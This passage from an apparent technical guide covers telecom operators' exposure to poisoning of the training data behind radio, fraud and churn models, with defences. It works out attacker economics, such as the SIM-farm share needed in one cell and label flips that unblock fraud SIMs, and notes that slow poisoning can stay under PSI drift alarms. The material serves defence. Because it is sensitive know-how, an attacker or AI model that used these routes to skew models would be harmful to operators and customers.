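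Ranking customers by uplift would also reduce the harm from fake accounts, because those accounts lapse with or without an offer. In the earlier example, the offer saves 75 of the first segment's 10,000 real customers, an uplift of 0.75 percentage points. Adding the 1,000 fake accounts lowers this to 0.68 points. The second segment's uplift is 2 points, so it keeps its budget. This protection works only if the fake accounts are split evenly between the group that receives the offer and the group that does not. Random assignment should achieve that in a large pilot, but in a small one a single dealer's batch could fall mostly in one group by chance.

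## Working out who can alter the data and what a shift would cost

An operator cannot guard every record equally. It needs to know which data an attacker could realistically change, and which models would then make expensive mistakes. Much of the information is already in its permission lists, sales systems and accounts, and a small team can work through it one model at a time:

1. List every source of data that the model learns from, including its labels and any pretrained model or outside dataset it started from.
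2. For each source, name everyone who can write to it. This includes customers who create records by using a phone as well as engineers who can edit them.
3. Estimate the largest share of the training data that each of them could supply, both across the whole network and within the smallest group of cells, SIMs or customers that the model treats separately.
4. Work out how soon a false record would reach a training run, and how long it would stay in the data.
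5. Put a price on the decisions that the model would get wrong.

Permission lists can understate who is able to write to a source. The O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) warns that a malicious xApp might use the identifier of a legitimate one, leaving the operator unable to tell which app had made a change. *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes a risk in Kubernetes, the software that often runs such apps. Unless the operator turns the default setting off, Kubernetes gives each app a credential that can let it bypass the platform's permission checks and reach the points where neighbouring apps receive their data. The team should therefore test what each app can do as well as read what the design allows.

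### Who can write to each source

The table applies the procedure to the main sources of an operator's training data. The last column separates evidence that someone can access the data from evidence that anyone has used that access to poison a model.

| Source | Who can change the data | Largest plausible share | Earliest route into training | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (measurement reports, traffic) | Customers, owners of SIM farms, anyone with a rogue base station nearby | Small across the network, large in one cell | The next retraining on KPIs | False reports in the laboratory; real SIM-box traffic in live networks |
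| Base stations (KPIs, counters, federated updates) | Equipment suppliers, maintenance staff, intruders | All of one cell's data | The next retraining, or the next federated round | Poisoned forecasts in simulation |
| RIC applications | App suppliers, anyone who compromises their software | Every cell the app can write about | At once if a model learns while it runs | Laboratory attacks on live inputs; false training data from an rApp only as a scenario |
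| Shared databases | Apps and administrators with write access, intruders | Potentially everything stored | The next retraining | A malicious xApp rewrote live records in the laboratory |
| CDRs | Customers, through the calls they make; billing staff and intruders, by editing | Customers: their own records. Staff: potentially all | The end of the collection period, often some weeks | Fraudsters disguise their calls in live networks; intruders have stolen call records |
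| Customer reports | Anyone with an account | Large for a number that few people report | When the operator accepts the report as a label | Mass false reporting in email and app stores |
| Analysts' verdicts | Analysts, and people who bribe or deceive them | The cases they handle | When they close a case | One former fraudster's account of bribes |
| Dealers' accounts | Dealers and their staff | Most new accounts from one shop | After the account passes the model's filters | A regulator found fictitious contracts |
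| Suppliers' models, labels and outside data | The supplier, its staff, intruders | All of it | On delivery | A backdoor planted in an xApp in the laboratory |

Several rows contain proof of access from live networks. None contains a documented case of someone using that access to skew an operator's model.

Outsiders can easily reach the first row but supply only a little of the data, whereas a database administrator could change nearly all of it. An operator that considers only break-ins will miss attacks through phones, customer reports and dealers, which use the system much as its designers intended.

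Mayhoub and colleagues note that external monitoring and analytics systems also feed data into O-RAN. The organisation that runs such a system may fail to protect it, according to *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), an earlier version of the O-RAN Alliance's analysis published by the European standards body ETSI. An attacker could then corrupt the data before the operator receives it. The operator's access controls would not stop the false data, because it would arrive through an approved connection.

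### Which attackers have which access

ETSI divides attackers into cyber-criminals, insiders, hacktivists, cyber-terrorists, "script kiddies" with little technical skill, and nation-states. This list is reasonable for a network but of little use for training data, where an operator needs to know which data each attacker can reach and what they would gain from a skewed model.

**Fraud gangs** can create CDRs with their own SIM cards, file false reports, and pay or deceive analysts and dealers. They have a clear reason to skew a fraud model but hardly any to skew a traffic forecast, because doing so earns them nothing. Cost also limits them. At the $20 a card that the former SIM-box operator mentioned, 1,000 SIMs cost $20,000 before equipment, so a gang would need to expect to make more than that from the fraud a skewed model misses.

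**Insiders** may have direct access to the stored data. ETSI lists an internal attacker who poisons the training data or models held in O-RAN's central management layer, where operators usually train their models. An insider needs far fewer changes than an outsider because they can choose which records or labels to alter. Insiders may also be working for someone else, so when the operator assesses what a gang can access, it should include the access of any employee the gang could bribe.

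**Malicious suppliers** can abuse the operator's trust in their software. Riggio distinguishes a malicious vendor from an honest one whose build system an attacker has compromised. In both cases the rApp arrives through the proper channel and uses permissions that the operator granted. It could misreport performance or bias other models' training data, and the platform itself would produce worse and worse policies. Riggio also includes a harmless rApp with more permissions than it needs, because an intruder who takes it over inherits them all.

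In one of Riggio's hypothetical scenarios, a compromised rApp lies dormant after installation, then slowly shifts network resources away from the slice that serves business customers. Each change looks plausible, so the operator blames seasonal growth in demand and starts a capacity review. The rApp biases its own policies rather than a training set, but a skewed model could lead to the same misdiagnosis.

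It is unclear how well operators can check where an rApp came from. Riggio wrote in July 2026 that O-RAN specifications do not require suppliers to sign their packages cryptographically, but an O-RAN Alliance security update from earlier that year lists both vendor signing and signature verification as mandatory. An operator can check its own network by asking each supplier for the signature and testing whether the platform rejects an unsigned package, though a signed app may still be malicious.

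**State intruders** have the skill and patience to reach systems that a gang cannot. In 2024 US authorities disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American operators and stolen customers' call records, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The intruders therefore had access to one of the sources in the table, but stealing records requires only read access, and the public accounts describe spying, not altered training data. An operator that finds such an intruder should check whether the stolen credentials also allowed writing and, if they did, treat every training set from that period as suspect.

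Read access is also somewhat useful to a poisoner. The O-RAN Alliance describes an attacker who queries the database or the model to learn which algorithm the operator uses, then designs false data to affect that algorithm most. The assessment should therefore cover the sources an attacker can read as well as those they can write to.

### How far the O-RAN risk ratings help

The O-RAN Alliance rates each threat by combining its severity with its likelihood. These are the ratings in version 5, finished in December 2024, for the threats closest to model skewing:

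| Threat | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting or modifying training samples | High | Low | Medium |
| Giving training data false labels | High | Low | Medium |
| Injecting false data through a compromised source, without knowing the algorithm | High | Medium | High |
| Poisoning slowly, with full knowledge of the algorithm | High | Medium | High |
| Modifying data so that the trained model is skewed | High | Medium | High |
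| Manipulating feedback so that the trained model is skewed | High | Medium | High |

The ratings show that the Alliance takes skewing seriously and counts feedback as a separate route of attack, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to protect first. Inserting training samples and injecting false data through a compromised source are nearly the same attack, yet one has a low likelihood rating and the other a medium one. An attack that needs full knowledge of the algorithm has the same likelihood rating as one that needs none. The Alliance mostly explains its ratings by saying that the attack needs "sophistication" or "high sophistication", and it gives no incident counts to support them.

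The Alliance's ratings also don't reflect an operator's own circumstances. The Alliance gives false labels a low likelihood because it thinks they take great skill to introduce. That may be true of a radio model whose labels sit in a protected database, but it is wrong for a fraud model that accepts customer reports as labels. The analysis covers the radio network, not fraud or churn models, so an operator has to rate those itself.

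Riggio argues that official assessments underrate malicious rApps, because a model that has learned from false feedback can keep doing harm after the operator removes the false policy. The mechanism is sound, but Riggio supports it with a scenario rather than a measurement. And the Alliance's version 5 already gives a high risk rating to a malicious rApp that exploits the platform's services.

The O-RAN Alliance's analysis had reached version 8 by February 2026, and the Alliance planned to revise its risk ratings that year to reflect stronger security requirements. Its mandatory requirements now include preventing data poisoning and sourcing data securely. A requirement does not guarantee that a supplier has met it, so an operator should lower a rating only after testing the control in its own network.

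Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, linked the threats in O-RAN specifications to published attacks, defences and known software flaws. They found that critical components, including the central management layer, faced dozens of specified threats but had little or no experimental testing. Their collection included only 35 academic papers, so they may have missed some tests. Operators usually train their models in the management layer, so if this finding holds, training happens in one of the least tested parts of the system.

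### SIM farms and the attacker's local share

Two police operations in 2025 show how many SIM cards one group can collect. In September, the US Secret Service announced that it had dismantled a network in the New York area with more than 300 SIM servers and over 100,000 SIM cards (Fortune, 2025). The devices were within 35 miles of the United Nations, where world leaders were about to meet. Bloomberg Government's *Secret Service Thwarts Plot to Take Out Cell Service Near UN* (2025) gives the same totals and adds that the network had been used to threaten senior US officials and showed signs of foreign involvement. The group in the Europol-backed case mentioned earlier had 40,000 active cards.

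Investigators said the New York network could have disabled cell towers and jammed emergency calls, but neither report mentions an attempt to influence a model. For an exposure assessment, it is enough that the seizures prove attackers can own SIM cards on this scale.

An attacker can place SIMs in a single area, where they make up a much larger share than they would across the whole customer base. If an operator has 5 million SIMs, an attacker with 1,000 of them controls 0.02%, and one with 100,000 controls 2%. In an area with 3,000 real SIMs, however, 1,000 extra ones make up 1,000 / 4,000, or 25% of those active.

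With h honest SIMs in an area, an attacker who wants a share s needs

a = s × h / (1 − s)

An attacker would need 158 SIMs to hold 5% of those in the area above, and 3,000 to hold half. If one person or group owned all 100,000 cards in a farm, they could hold a quarter of the SIMs in 100 such areas at once.

The attacker's share of records can be higher still. If each of the 1,000 cards produced ten times as many records as a normal one, the attacker would supply 10,000 of every 13,000 records from the area, or 77%. An operator should therefore calculate the share in the unit its model uses, such as SIMs, calls, measurement reports or megabytes.

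The unit also determines whether the number of cards matters. A SIM bank can hold many more cards than its radio modules can use at once. An attacker trying to skew a model of a cell's busy-hour load is limited by how many modules can transmit together and how much traffic they can send. A large stock of cards is more useful against a fraud or churn model, because each card becomes a separate row even if the attacker uses it for only an hour a month.

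The team can use this calculation to find its weakest areas. For each model, the team identifies the smallest group that gets a separate decision, such as one cell at one hour or the customers of one dealer, and counts the honest records in that group. Groups with few honest records are the easiest to attack, but they are not always worth attacking, since a decision about a small group usually affects few people.

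### How long false data stays in training

The attacker's share also depends on how much history the model trains on. Suppose the 1,000 SIMs stay in the area for one week and behave like normal ones. If the operator trains on that week alone, they supply 25% of the records. If it trains on four weeks, they supply 1,000 out of 13,000, or 7.7%.

A longer training window dilutes a short attack but keeps the false records for longer. Records from a week-long attack drop out of a four-week window after a month, but with a one-year window they might influence twelve monthly retrainings. For each model, the team should record the window length, the time between retrainings, and any delay before labels arrive.

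ETSI warns that an attacker can feed bad data to models that learn while they run. The operator then has no time to inspect the records between collection and training. There is more time with a model that counts a prepaid customer as lost after 180 days without a top-up, because it cannot learn from a fake account's apparent departure until then. The operator might have discovered a dealer's fraud by that point, but somebody would still have to remove the fake accounts from the training data.

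### A formula for the damage

The loss from a skewed model is

loss = change in error rate × decisions per year × cost per error × years until detection

The change in error rate is the skewed model's error rate minus that of the model the operator would otherwise have used. Errors that both models make do not count, because the attack did not cause them.

Suppose fraudsters attempt 10,000 frauds a year worth $2,000 each, and skewing lowers a detector's recall from 80% to 70%. The operator misses another 1,000 frauds and loses an extra $2 million a year. If it finds the problem after three months, the extra loss is $500,000. This assumes that missed frauds are worth as much on average as the others. An attacker would prefer the model to miss the most valuable ones, which would increase the loss.

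Losses start when the skewed model goes into use, which may be weeks after the attacker planted the first false record, and continue until a corrected model replaces it. The operator should therefore count the time needed for repair as well as the time needed to notice the error. If the operator in the example took three months to notice the error and one more to retrain and release a clean model, it would lose about $0.67 million.

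The operator should calculate the cost of each type of error separately. In the earlier example of a risk-score band, false labels led a detector to unblock 600 fraudulent SIMs and 400 honest ones. If a missed fraudulent SIM costs $500 a month and a wrongly blocked customer costs $50, the attack costs 600 × $500 = $300,000 and saves 400 × $50 = $20,000, a net loss of $280,000 a month. Multiplying the net increase of 200 errors by $500 would give only $100,000, understating the loss by almost two thirds.

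Operators can rank models by how much damage a shift would do and how easily someone could cause it, then first protect the models that rank high on both. This is more useful than estimating expected yearly loss, which would rest on a guess about the probability of an attack because there is no documented case to count.

### Network, energy, investment and customer costs

The same formula works for other models once the operator decides what counts as an error. These figures are invented to show the method:

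| Effect of the skewed model | Extra errors in a year | Cost per error | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cells stay awake for one unnecessary hour a day | 365,000 cell-hours | $0.20 of electricity | $73,000 |
| 200 cells become congested for one hour a day | 73,000 cell-hours | $5 in lost sales and compensation | $365,000 |
| 100 sites receive new equipment a year too early | 100 purchases of $50,000 | $4,000 in financing, at 8% | $400,000 |
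| 125 more customers leave because offers go to the wrong people | 125 customers | $300 in lost profit | $37,500 |

The energy model makes by far the most errors but causes one of the smaller losses, so an error count is a bad guide to which models to protect. The loss in the investment row depends heavily on later demand. If demand catches up after a year, the operator has lost only the cost of financing $5 million early. If it never does, the operator has wasted most of the $5 million, less whatever it can recover by moving the equipment elsewhere.

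Some effects are hard to express as a yearly average. Congestion can prevent an emergency call, and the operator may have legal duties to meet as well as losing sales. Wrongly blocked customers may need refunds, and staff have to investigate their complaints. The team should record such effects separately, because a single life-threatening failure would not be visible in an average of $5 per cell-hour.

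SIM boxes provide some evidence that fraudulent traffic can affect investment. GSMA explains that a bypassed call uses two radio channels, one for the SIM box and one for the person who answers, while an ordinary incoming call uses only one. SIM boxes also concentrate large volumes of calls in a few cells and can occupy much of their capacity from early morning until late at night, which may leave nearby customers unable to make calls. GSMA says some boxes use more than 32 SIMs at once in one place, and that operators may have to install extra radio equipment or even new antenna sites just to compensate.

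This is the closest thing to a field example of real traffic distorting a capacity plan, but the document's text dates from January 2015 or earlier. Version 1.1, dated April 2023, changed only the logo. GSMA doesn't say how much the unnecessary investment was or which operator made it. It describes network planning in general, not a forecasting model, and any distortion was a side effect of the fraud.

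An operator could measure the effect on its own network by removing the traffic of confirmed SIM-box cards from past records, rerunning the capacity forecast, and comparing the equipment needed under each forecast. The difference in cost would be a lower limit, because traffic from undetected SIM boxes would remain in both versions.

### What industry fraud totals leave out

Industry estimates of telecommunications fraud run to tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, but these totals do not measure losses from model skewing. They combine many kinds of fraud, and a stolen identity or an unpaid bill adds to them whether or not a model made a mistake. Even when a detector misses a fraud, the total does not show whether someone had skewed the detector, the fraudster evaded it, or it was just weak.

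Taking a percentage of such a total would not help either, because nobody has measured the right percentage. The totals also omit some of the damage skewing could do, such as wasted electricity, equipment bought too early and retention offers sent to the wrong customers. An operator's own records of attempted fraud are a better starting point for the damage formula, although they too omit fraud the operator never discovered.

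## Checking data before a model is trained on it

Once an operator knows which data an attacker could reach, it can start checking those records. It should check them before engineers begin designing the model and again before the final training run, because Mayhoub and colleagues point to evidence that poisoned data can also distort earlier steps, such as choosing features and tuning the model's settings.

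The checks work best in this order:

1. **Origin and history.** Did a known source send the record, and has anyone changed it since?
2. **Format and range.** Does every field hold the right kind of value, within possible limits?
3. **Physical facts.** Could real equipment and real customers have produced these values together?
4. **Independent sources.** Does a system that the same attacker could not alter show the same thing?
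5. **Distribution.** Has the mix of records changed over time?

Checks that take little effort and give clear answers come first, and the later ones depend on them. Agreement between two databases is weak evidence that the data is correct if one person could have written to both. Operators should quarantine records that fail a check rather than delete them, because an odd record may be genuine. Zheng and Li's filter, for example, may have discarded real traffic peaks.

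### Why a signed record can still be false

A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the record in transit. Neither shows whether the record matches the traffic or radio signal it describes, so a false load figure signed by a base station still has a valid signature.

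Al-Eryani (2026) writes in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, "Authentication of a channel does not confer truthfulness of its content." A phone can even mislead a model with accurate reports, by creating the condition it reports. The rogue base station described earlier exploited the same gap from outside, through uncompromised phones and encrypted reports. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) gives a physical example in which someone repeatedly cuts the power to a radio unit. This causes a surge of real handovers, and the resulting KPIs can deceive a detector that has never encountered such a case.

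Checks on origin are still worth having because they expose changes to stored records, and an attacker who can change those records has far more influence than one who controls a few phones. For each batch of data, the log should show the source, the collection time, the software version and every later correction, including who made it and why. For each label, it should show who or what assigned it and on what evidence. Nobody who can edit the data should be able to edit the log.

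In *Closing the Visibility Gap*, Yu, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) built a tamper-evident log for O-RAN radio units, the parts of a base station that send and receive the radio signal. They note that an authenticated unit can still falsify its KPIs or ignore the operator's policies. Their software records the unit's configuration and the commands it receives, and computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs until a single value represents the whole log, so changing any entry changes that value. The software signs the value with a key protected by a security chip and sends it to a central store. Each cycle took about 200 milliseconds.

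An operator could protect training data in the same way, by storing a signed hash of each batch when it arrives and checking the batch against it before training. This would expose the rApp in the earlier congestion example, which rewrote a cell's load records after the operator had stored them, but not a base station that reported false loads from the start.

### Format and range

A basic format check can stop an attack that defeats more sophisticated software. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) examines a malicious xApp that replaces letters in stored signalling messages with look-alikes from other alphabets. The altered words look the same to a person but are different to a computer. The data contained 1,016 messages, including 20 instances of a denial-of-service attack. The researchers altered letters in five messages, two of them from attacks.

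The researchers tried ten autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag whatever they reproduce badly. All ten crashed at the first altered message. A general-purpose language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, processed every message in 0.07 seconds or less on average but was poor at finding the attacks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.087 to 0.319. Most of the autoencoders had scored above 0.75 on unaltered messages.

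Dayaratne and colleagues suggest that better prompts could make the language model more accurate. For this attack, a list of permitted message names looks like a simpler remedy. Technical standards define the names, so a short program can quarantine any message whose name is not on the list. The program should also raise an alarm, because the researchers warn that an attacker could use altered letters to hide messages from a program that skips what it cannot read.

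Range limits should fit each cell. In the congestion example, 400 megabits per second was possible for the capacity cell but not for the coverage cell, which could carry only 150. The format should also distinguish zero from missing data, so that a sleeping cell does not enter the training set as a cell with no demand.

A range check won't stop an attacker who keeps false values within the normal range, as Lacava and colleagues did with one of their triggers.

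### Agreement with physical facts

Values can be plausible on their own but impossible in combination. For example, a SIM cannot make calls from two cities 300 kilometres apart within ten minutes, and a cell cannot deliver more data than its radio resources can carry.

*Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested whether such relationships could reveal a misbehaving device. The researchers connected a programmable radio to a 5G test network and made it break transmission rules in three ways while it still passed every authentication and integrity check. They then compared signal measurements with the base station's record of its instructions to the device. A separate spectrum monitor independently observed the transmissions.

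| Behaviour of the device | Inconsistent samples, weaker version | Inconsistent samples, stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Transmits too powerfully | 9–12% | 18–24% |
| Lets its timing drift | 11–14% | 35–41% |
| Transmits without permission | 17–21% | 48–53% |

In normal operation, fewer than 1% of samples were inconsistent. No single measurement revealed the misbehaviour reliably. When the timing drifted slowly, the values looked normal at first and diverged only after several minutes.

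The separation would probably be less clear in a live network. The test devices stayed still in a shielded room, whereas real phones move and encounter interference, both of which also disturb these relationships. An operator would have to measure the normal rate of inconsistency in its own cells before choosing an alarm level. Because most of the measurements came from one base station, an attacker who controlled it could falsify them all consistently, leaving only the spectrum monitor's data to contradict them.

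### Putting new base stations on probation

Signal strength also follows physical rules. As a car approaches a distant mast, the mast's signal usually strengthens gradually, while the signal from a nearby rogue transmitter may appear suddenly and strengthen very quickly. *Zero Trust Rule-Based Protocol for Secure 5G Handover Against Rogue Base Stations* (Saedi, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to filter measurement reports.

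Their filter puts every newly reported base station on probation for ten consecutive samples, during which no phone may move to it. If the station's signal jumps by more than 3.17 decibels between two samples, the filter blocks the station and removes it from the reports. Otherwise, the station becomes a candidate for handover. The filter keeps checking after probation, so it can still block a station that starts to behave suspiciously.

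In the largest simulation, with 1,000 legitimate stations and 180 rogues, the filter was 98% accurate, but a filter that blocked nothing would have been 85% accurate. The tested filter missed 14 rogues, or about 8% of them. At 98% accuracy, it made roughly 24 errors among the 1,180 stations, so it probably also blocked about ten legitimate ones.

The limit of 3.17 decibels was the largest jump from any legitimate station in simulated drives. Saedi and colleagues acknowledge that the right limit depends on speed, transmission power and surroundings, that reflections between city buildings can cause a jump like a rogue station's, and that a rogue station whose signal rises gradually could get past the filter. They have not tested the filter on a live network.

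The method was designed to protect handovers, which cannot wait long. At ten samples a second, its probation period lasts one second, during which a car at 115 km/h travels 32 metres. Training has no such deadline, so an operator could keep a new station's measurements out of the training set for days, until someone has confirmed that the station exists.

### Reported cells against the network map

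An operator knows where it has built its cells, so it can look for reports of cells that should not be there. *Murat* (Nakarmi, Ersoy and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at the equipment maker Ericsson, tested this idea in a real operator's 4G network. It used ordinary measurement reports from the phones of people passing by, which needed no new software.

Phones identify nearby cells by a short number, and 4G has only 504 of these numbers, so operators reuse them in different places. The system therefore needed a record of which numbers belonged near each cell. The operator's map didn't give locations, but it listed which cells could hand phones over directly to each other. When the researchers counted only those cells as neighbours in an early test, the system wrongly flagged 63 identities. Adding the neighbours of neighbours reduced this to one, and going one step further reduced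 it to zero.

For the trial, the researchers briefly switched on a fake base station that broadcast its presence without attacking anyone. They analysed 7,739 reports covering 36 real cells. The system flagged every identity the fake station used and raised no false alarms.

This was the easiest case for a map check, because the researchers had chosen identities that no nearby cell was using. *Devilray* (2026), a configurable fake base station for testing detectors, can copy the identity of a real neighbour, so a check of identities alone would accept it. A wider definition of "neighbour" also gives a fake station more identities to choose from. Nakarmi and colleagues recommend using the cells' actual locations where possible and updating the map automatically, since an old map makes new cells look fake. When checking past records for training, the operator should use the map as it stood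 on the day of each report.

3GPP's optional annex, *Examples of using measurement reports*, takes this approach. It suggests comparing both the identity and the frequency of a reported cell with the operator's deployment, because an identity that is legitimate on one frequency may be false on another.

### Phones, probes and billing systems

To check the signal strengths in a report, which a map check does not verify, the operator can compare the report with those from other phones connected to the same cell at about the same time. If 19 phones report a weak signal from a neighbouring cell and one reports a very strong signal, the operator should quarantine that report. The comparison needs generous limits because signal strength also differs between phones indoors and outdoors. It fails if an attacker controls most of the phones in the group, which someone with a SIM farm could arrange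 in a quiet cell.

Probes are test devices that the operator controls, such as fixed test phones or measuring equipment in a vehicle. They cover few places, but customers cannot influence what they report. If a probe repeatedly gets slow downloads from a cell whose KPIs show almost no load, the operator has good reason to distrust the KPIs. Operators can also check phones' reports against counters that the base station computes itself, such as its use of radio resources. Al-Eryani points out that a phone can influence those counters by sending real traffic but cannot forge them.

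Operators can also check KPIs against commercial records such as CDRs. In the congestion example, the capacity cell's true load was 30% of 500 megabits per second, or about 17 gigabytes every 15 minutes, while the false figure of 5% implied less than 3 gigabytes. The CDRs would still show usage close to the larger amount. One CDR may cover a long session across several cells, so the totals will never match exactly, but they should not differ by a factor of six.

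Bills are a weak check on call detail records (CDRs) because the billing system usually calculates them from the same CDRs. If a network element wrote a false CDR, the bill will repeat the error, but it can still reveal that someone later changed the copy used for training. Signalling records, which log the messages that phones and network equipment exchange to set up each call, are more independent. A CDR may be fake if it has no matching call setup, and somebody may have deleted a CDR if the signalling records show a call that the CDRs don't. For calls between operators, an operator can also compare its CDRs with the other operator's invoice.

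These comparisons could also expose some of the fake accounts that distort churn models. If an account has a contract and a payment but no sign that its SIM ever connected to the network, it is worth checking before it is counted as a lost customer. The comparisons do not help against SIM boxes, which make real calls that leave matching entries in all the records. They also do not catch real traffic sent to inflate a forecast, which is one reason to cap how much data any contributor can supply.

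### Training a detector to spot false KPIs

An operator can train a model to recognise false data instead of writing rules to detect it. Alimohammadi and colleagues did this in *KPI Poisoning* with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information from one record to the next and so can learn how values normally change over time.

The researchers emulated three base stations and 50 phones for three hours and recorded six KPIs for each phone every second, including throughput and share of radio resources. For randomly chosen phones and periods, they replaced the true values with artificial ones drawn from a distribution like the phone's own, but with the averages and spread multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5.

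The detector found between 62% and 99% of the false data. It found more when the alterations were larger and when it examined a longer sequence of records. The false-alarm rate also fell with longer sequences, but the paper shows that rate only in a graph.

Alimohammadi and colleagues note that small alterations are harder to detect but will probably do less harm. That is reasonable for live control, which they studied, but less reassuring for training, because small alterations that always shift the data in the same direction do not average out. If a cell's true load is 17% and an attacker multiplies every record by 1.2, the average becomes 20.4%. That would exceed the 20% limit in the earlier energy-saving example and keep the cell awake unnecessarily.

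Much the same team later built the detector into a larger defence. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, combined three safeguards on a test network with emulated base stations and phones:

- **A message inspector** searches incoming messages for patterns from 100 known attacks. It found all of them, but it cannot recognise a new attack.
- **The LSTM detector**, using sequences of ten records, found 98–99% of the false KPIs, even when the multiplier was only 1.2. It wrongly flagged 0.01–0.02% of honest records.
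- **An integrity check** regularly compares each running xApp's code with a trusted copy. It caught every change the researchers made, though an xApp that was malicious from the start would pass.

Together, inspecting messages and checking KPIs delayed the data by less than 80 milliseconds with 500 phones, which is fast enough for most xApps.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to 0.02% can produce more alarms than staff could investigate across a whole network. Fifty phones that each send a record every second produce 180,000 records an hour, and so 18 to 36 false alarms. For training, however, the operator can leave out the flagged records and investigate only when they cluster in one cell or come from one source. Losing one legitimate record in every 5,000 to 10,000 will hardly affect a model, unless the lost records are mostly genuine peaks.

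A more serious limitation of the high detection rates is that the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same kind of alteration, so the results do not show how well it would find other kinds. The researchers acknowledge that it may overlook slow, stealthy poisoning. The detector is also a trained model, so its training data need the same checks.

### Measuring a change in the mix of records

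Slow poisoning may be invisible in any single record but show up in the mix. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of records in each class at two times:

PSI = sum over all classes of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing has changed, the PSI is zero. Growing and shrinking classes both add to it, because the two factors always have the same sign. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, describes a PSI below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), on credit scoring, also uses 0.1 but sets the upper threshold at 0.25.

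Suppose an operator sorts a district's load records into three traffic classes: low, medium and high. At first the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. An attacker then moves ten percentage points from low to high each week. For the first week, the calculation is

(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

| Week | Low / medium / high | PSI against the week before | PSI against week 0 |
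|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.063 | 0.55 |

If an operator compares each week only with the week before, the measured difference never reaches the alarm level of 0.1, even though high-load records grow from a fifth of the total to half. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline, week 0, triggers the alarm in week 2.

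The total of 0.55 is three times the sum of the weekly scores because the PSI grows roughly with the square of the change. This favours a patient attacker, who could cut each weekly score to about a quarter of its value, or 0.015, by spreading the same change over six weeks instead of three.

Researchers studying internet traffic found similar problems long ago. *Adaptive algorithms for identifying large flows in IP traffic* (2009), which used France Telecom traffic, reports that a slow attack can look like normal variation within a one-minute window. It adds a separate five-minute window to catch such attacks. In *Network Traffic Anomalies Detection and Identification with Flow Monitoring* (2010), a forecasting method that continually updated itself came to treat anomalous traffic as normal.

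### When a fixed baseline raises false alarms

A fixed baseline catches slow attacks, but it also raises alarms when demand grows normally. If rising demand moves one percentage point of records from low to high each month, the PSI between one month and the next is below 0.001, but the PSI against the original baseline passes 0.1 in month 13 and keeps rising. Staff who see the same alarm every month may start to ignore it.

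The operator therefore needs both comparisons, one with the previous period to catch sudden changes and one with a fixed baseline to catch slow ones. It should replace the fixed baseline only after someone has explained the change using other evidence. Growth in demand, for example, should also appear in customer numbers and billed data, and should come from many customers. If a few SIMs or one supplier's equipment account for most of the change, the operator should keep the old baseline while staff investigate. Replacing the baseline automatically every few months would let a slow attacker's manipulated data become part of it.

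### Choosing an alarm level

The usual PSI thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 don't account for the number of records. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* explains that the right threshold falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of classes. By a standard approximation, if two samples of n records each come from the same distribution with three classes, the PSI will exceed 12/n by chance about 5% of the time. For 100 records that threshold is 0.12, so an alarm set at 0.1 would go off by chance more than 5% of the time. For 10,000 records it is 0.0012, and the PSI from even one of the attacker's weekly steps in the table would be about 50 times that, too large to be chance.

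A low alarm level can be very important for labels. In the earlier fraud example, an attacker unblocked a band of 1,000 SIMs by changing 101 labels, which lowered the fraud share from 60% to 49.9%. If 60% of an earlier month's 1,000 SIMs were labelled as fraud, the PSI between the two sets of labels is only 0.04. An operator using the usual alarm level of 0.1 would miss the change, although chance alone would rarely produce a PSI above 0.008 in samples of that size.

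The operator also has to measure drift in small groups, because a local attack can be too small to see in the network's totals. In the congestion example, half of the records for one cell and hour were false. If half of a group's records move from one class to another, the group's PSI is at least 1.1.

Checking many small groups produces more false alarms. A network with 1,000 cells has 24,000 combinations of cell and hour. With 112 records in each sample, chance alone would give about 1,500 of them a PSI above 0.1, but only about 20 a PSI above 0.25. The higher level would still catch the attack. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent than these figures suggest, because loads in successive quarter-hours resemble each other, so 112 such records contain less information than 112 independent ones. An operator can set a better level by calculating the PSI for past periods it has already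 checked and choosing a level that produces no more alarms than its staff can investigate.

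## Limiting the effect of bad data through training, feedback and release rules

Some misleading records, such as those of SIM-box calls, will pass every check because they describe real events. An operator can still limit how much such records change a model, stop the model's own decisions from producing more of them, and test each new version before it starts making decisions. These measures reduce accuracy, take staff time or cause delays, so they are most worthwhile for the models whose errors would be most expensive.

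### Capping what each contributor can supply

Bursztein advises preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. One way is to cap the number of records from each contributor. In the earlier example of a small area, 1,000 attacker-owned SIMs supplied 77% of the data because each produced ten times as many records as a normal SIM. If the operator keeps no more records from any SIM than a normal one produces, the attacker's share drops to 25%. The attacker would then need 10,000 SIMs to get back to 77%, raising the cost from $20,000 to $200,000 at $20 a card.

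A softer version gives each additional record less weight. If an account's first report counts as 1, its second as 1/2 and its third as 1/3, then 1,000 reports from one account count as about 7.5. But one report from each of 1,000 accounts still counts as 1,000.

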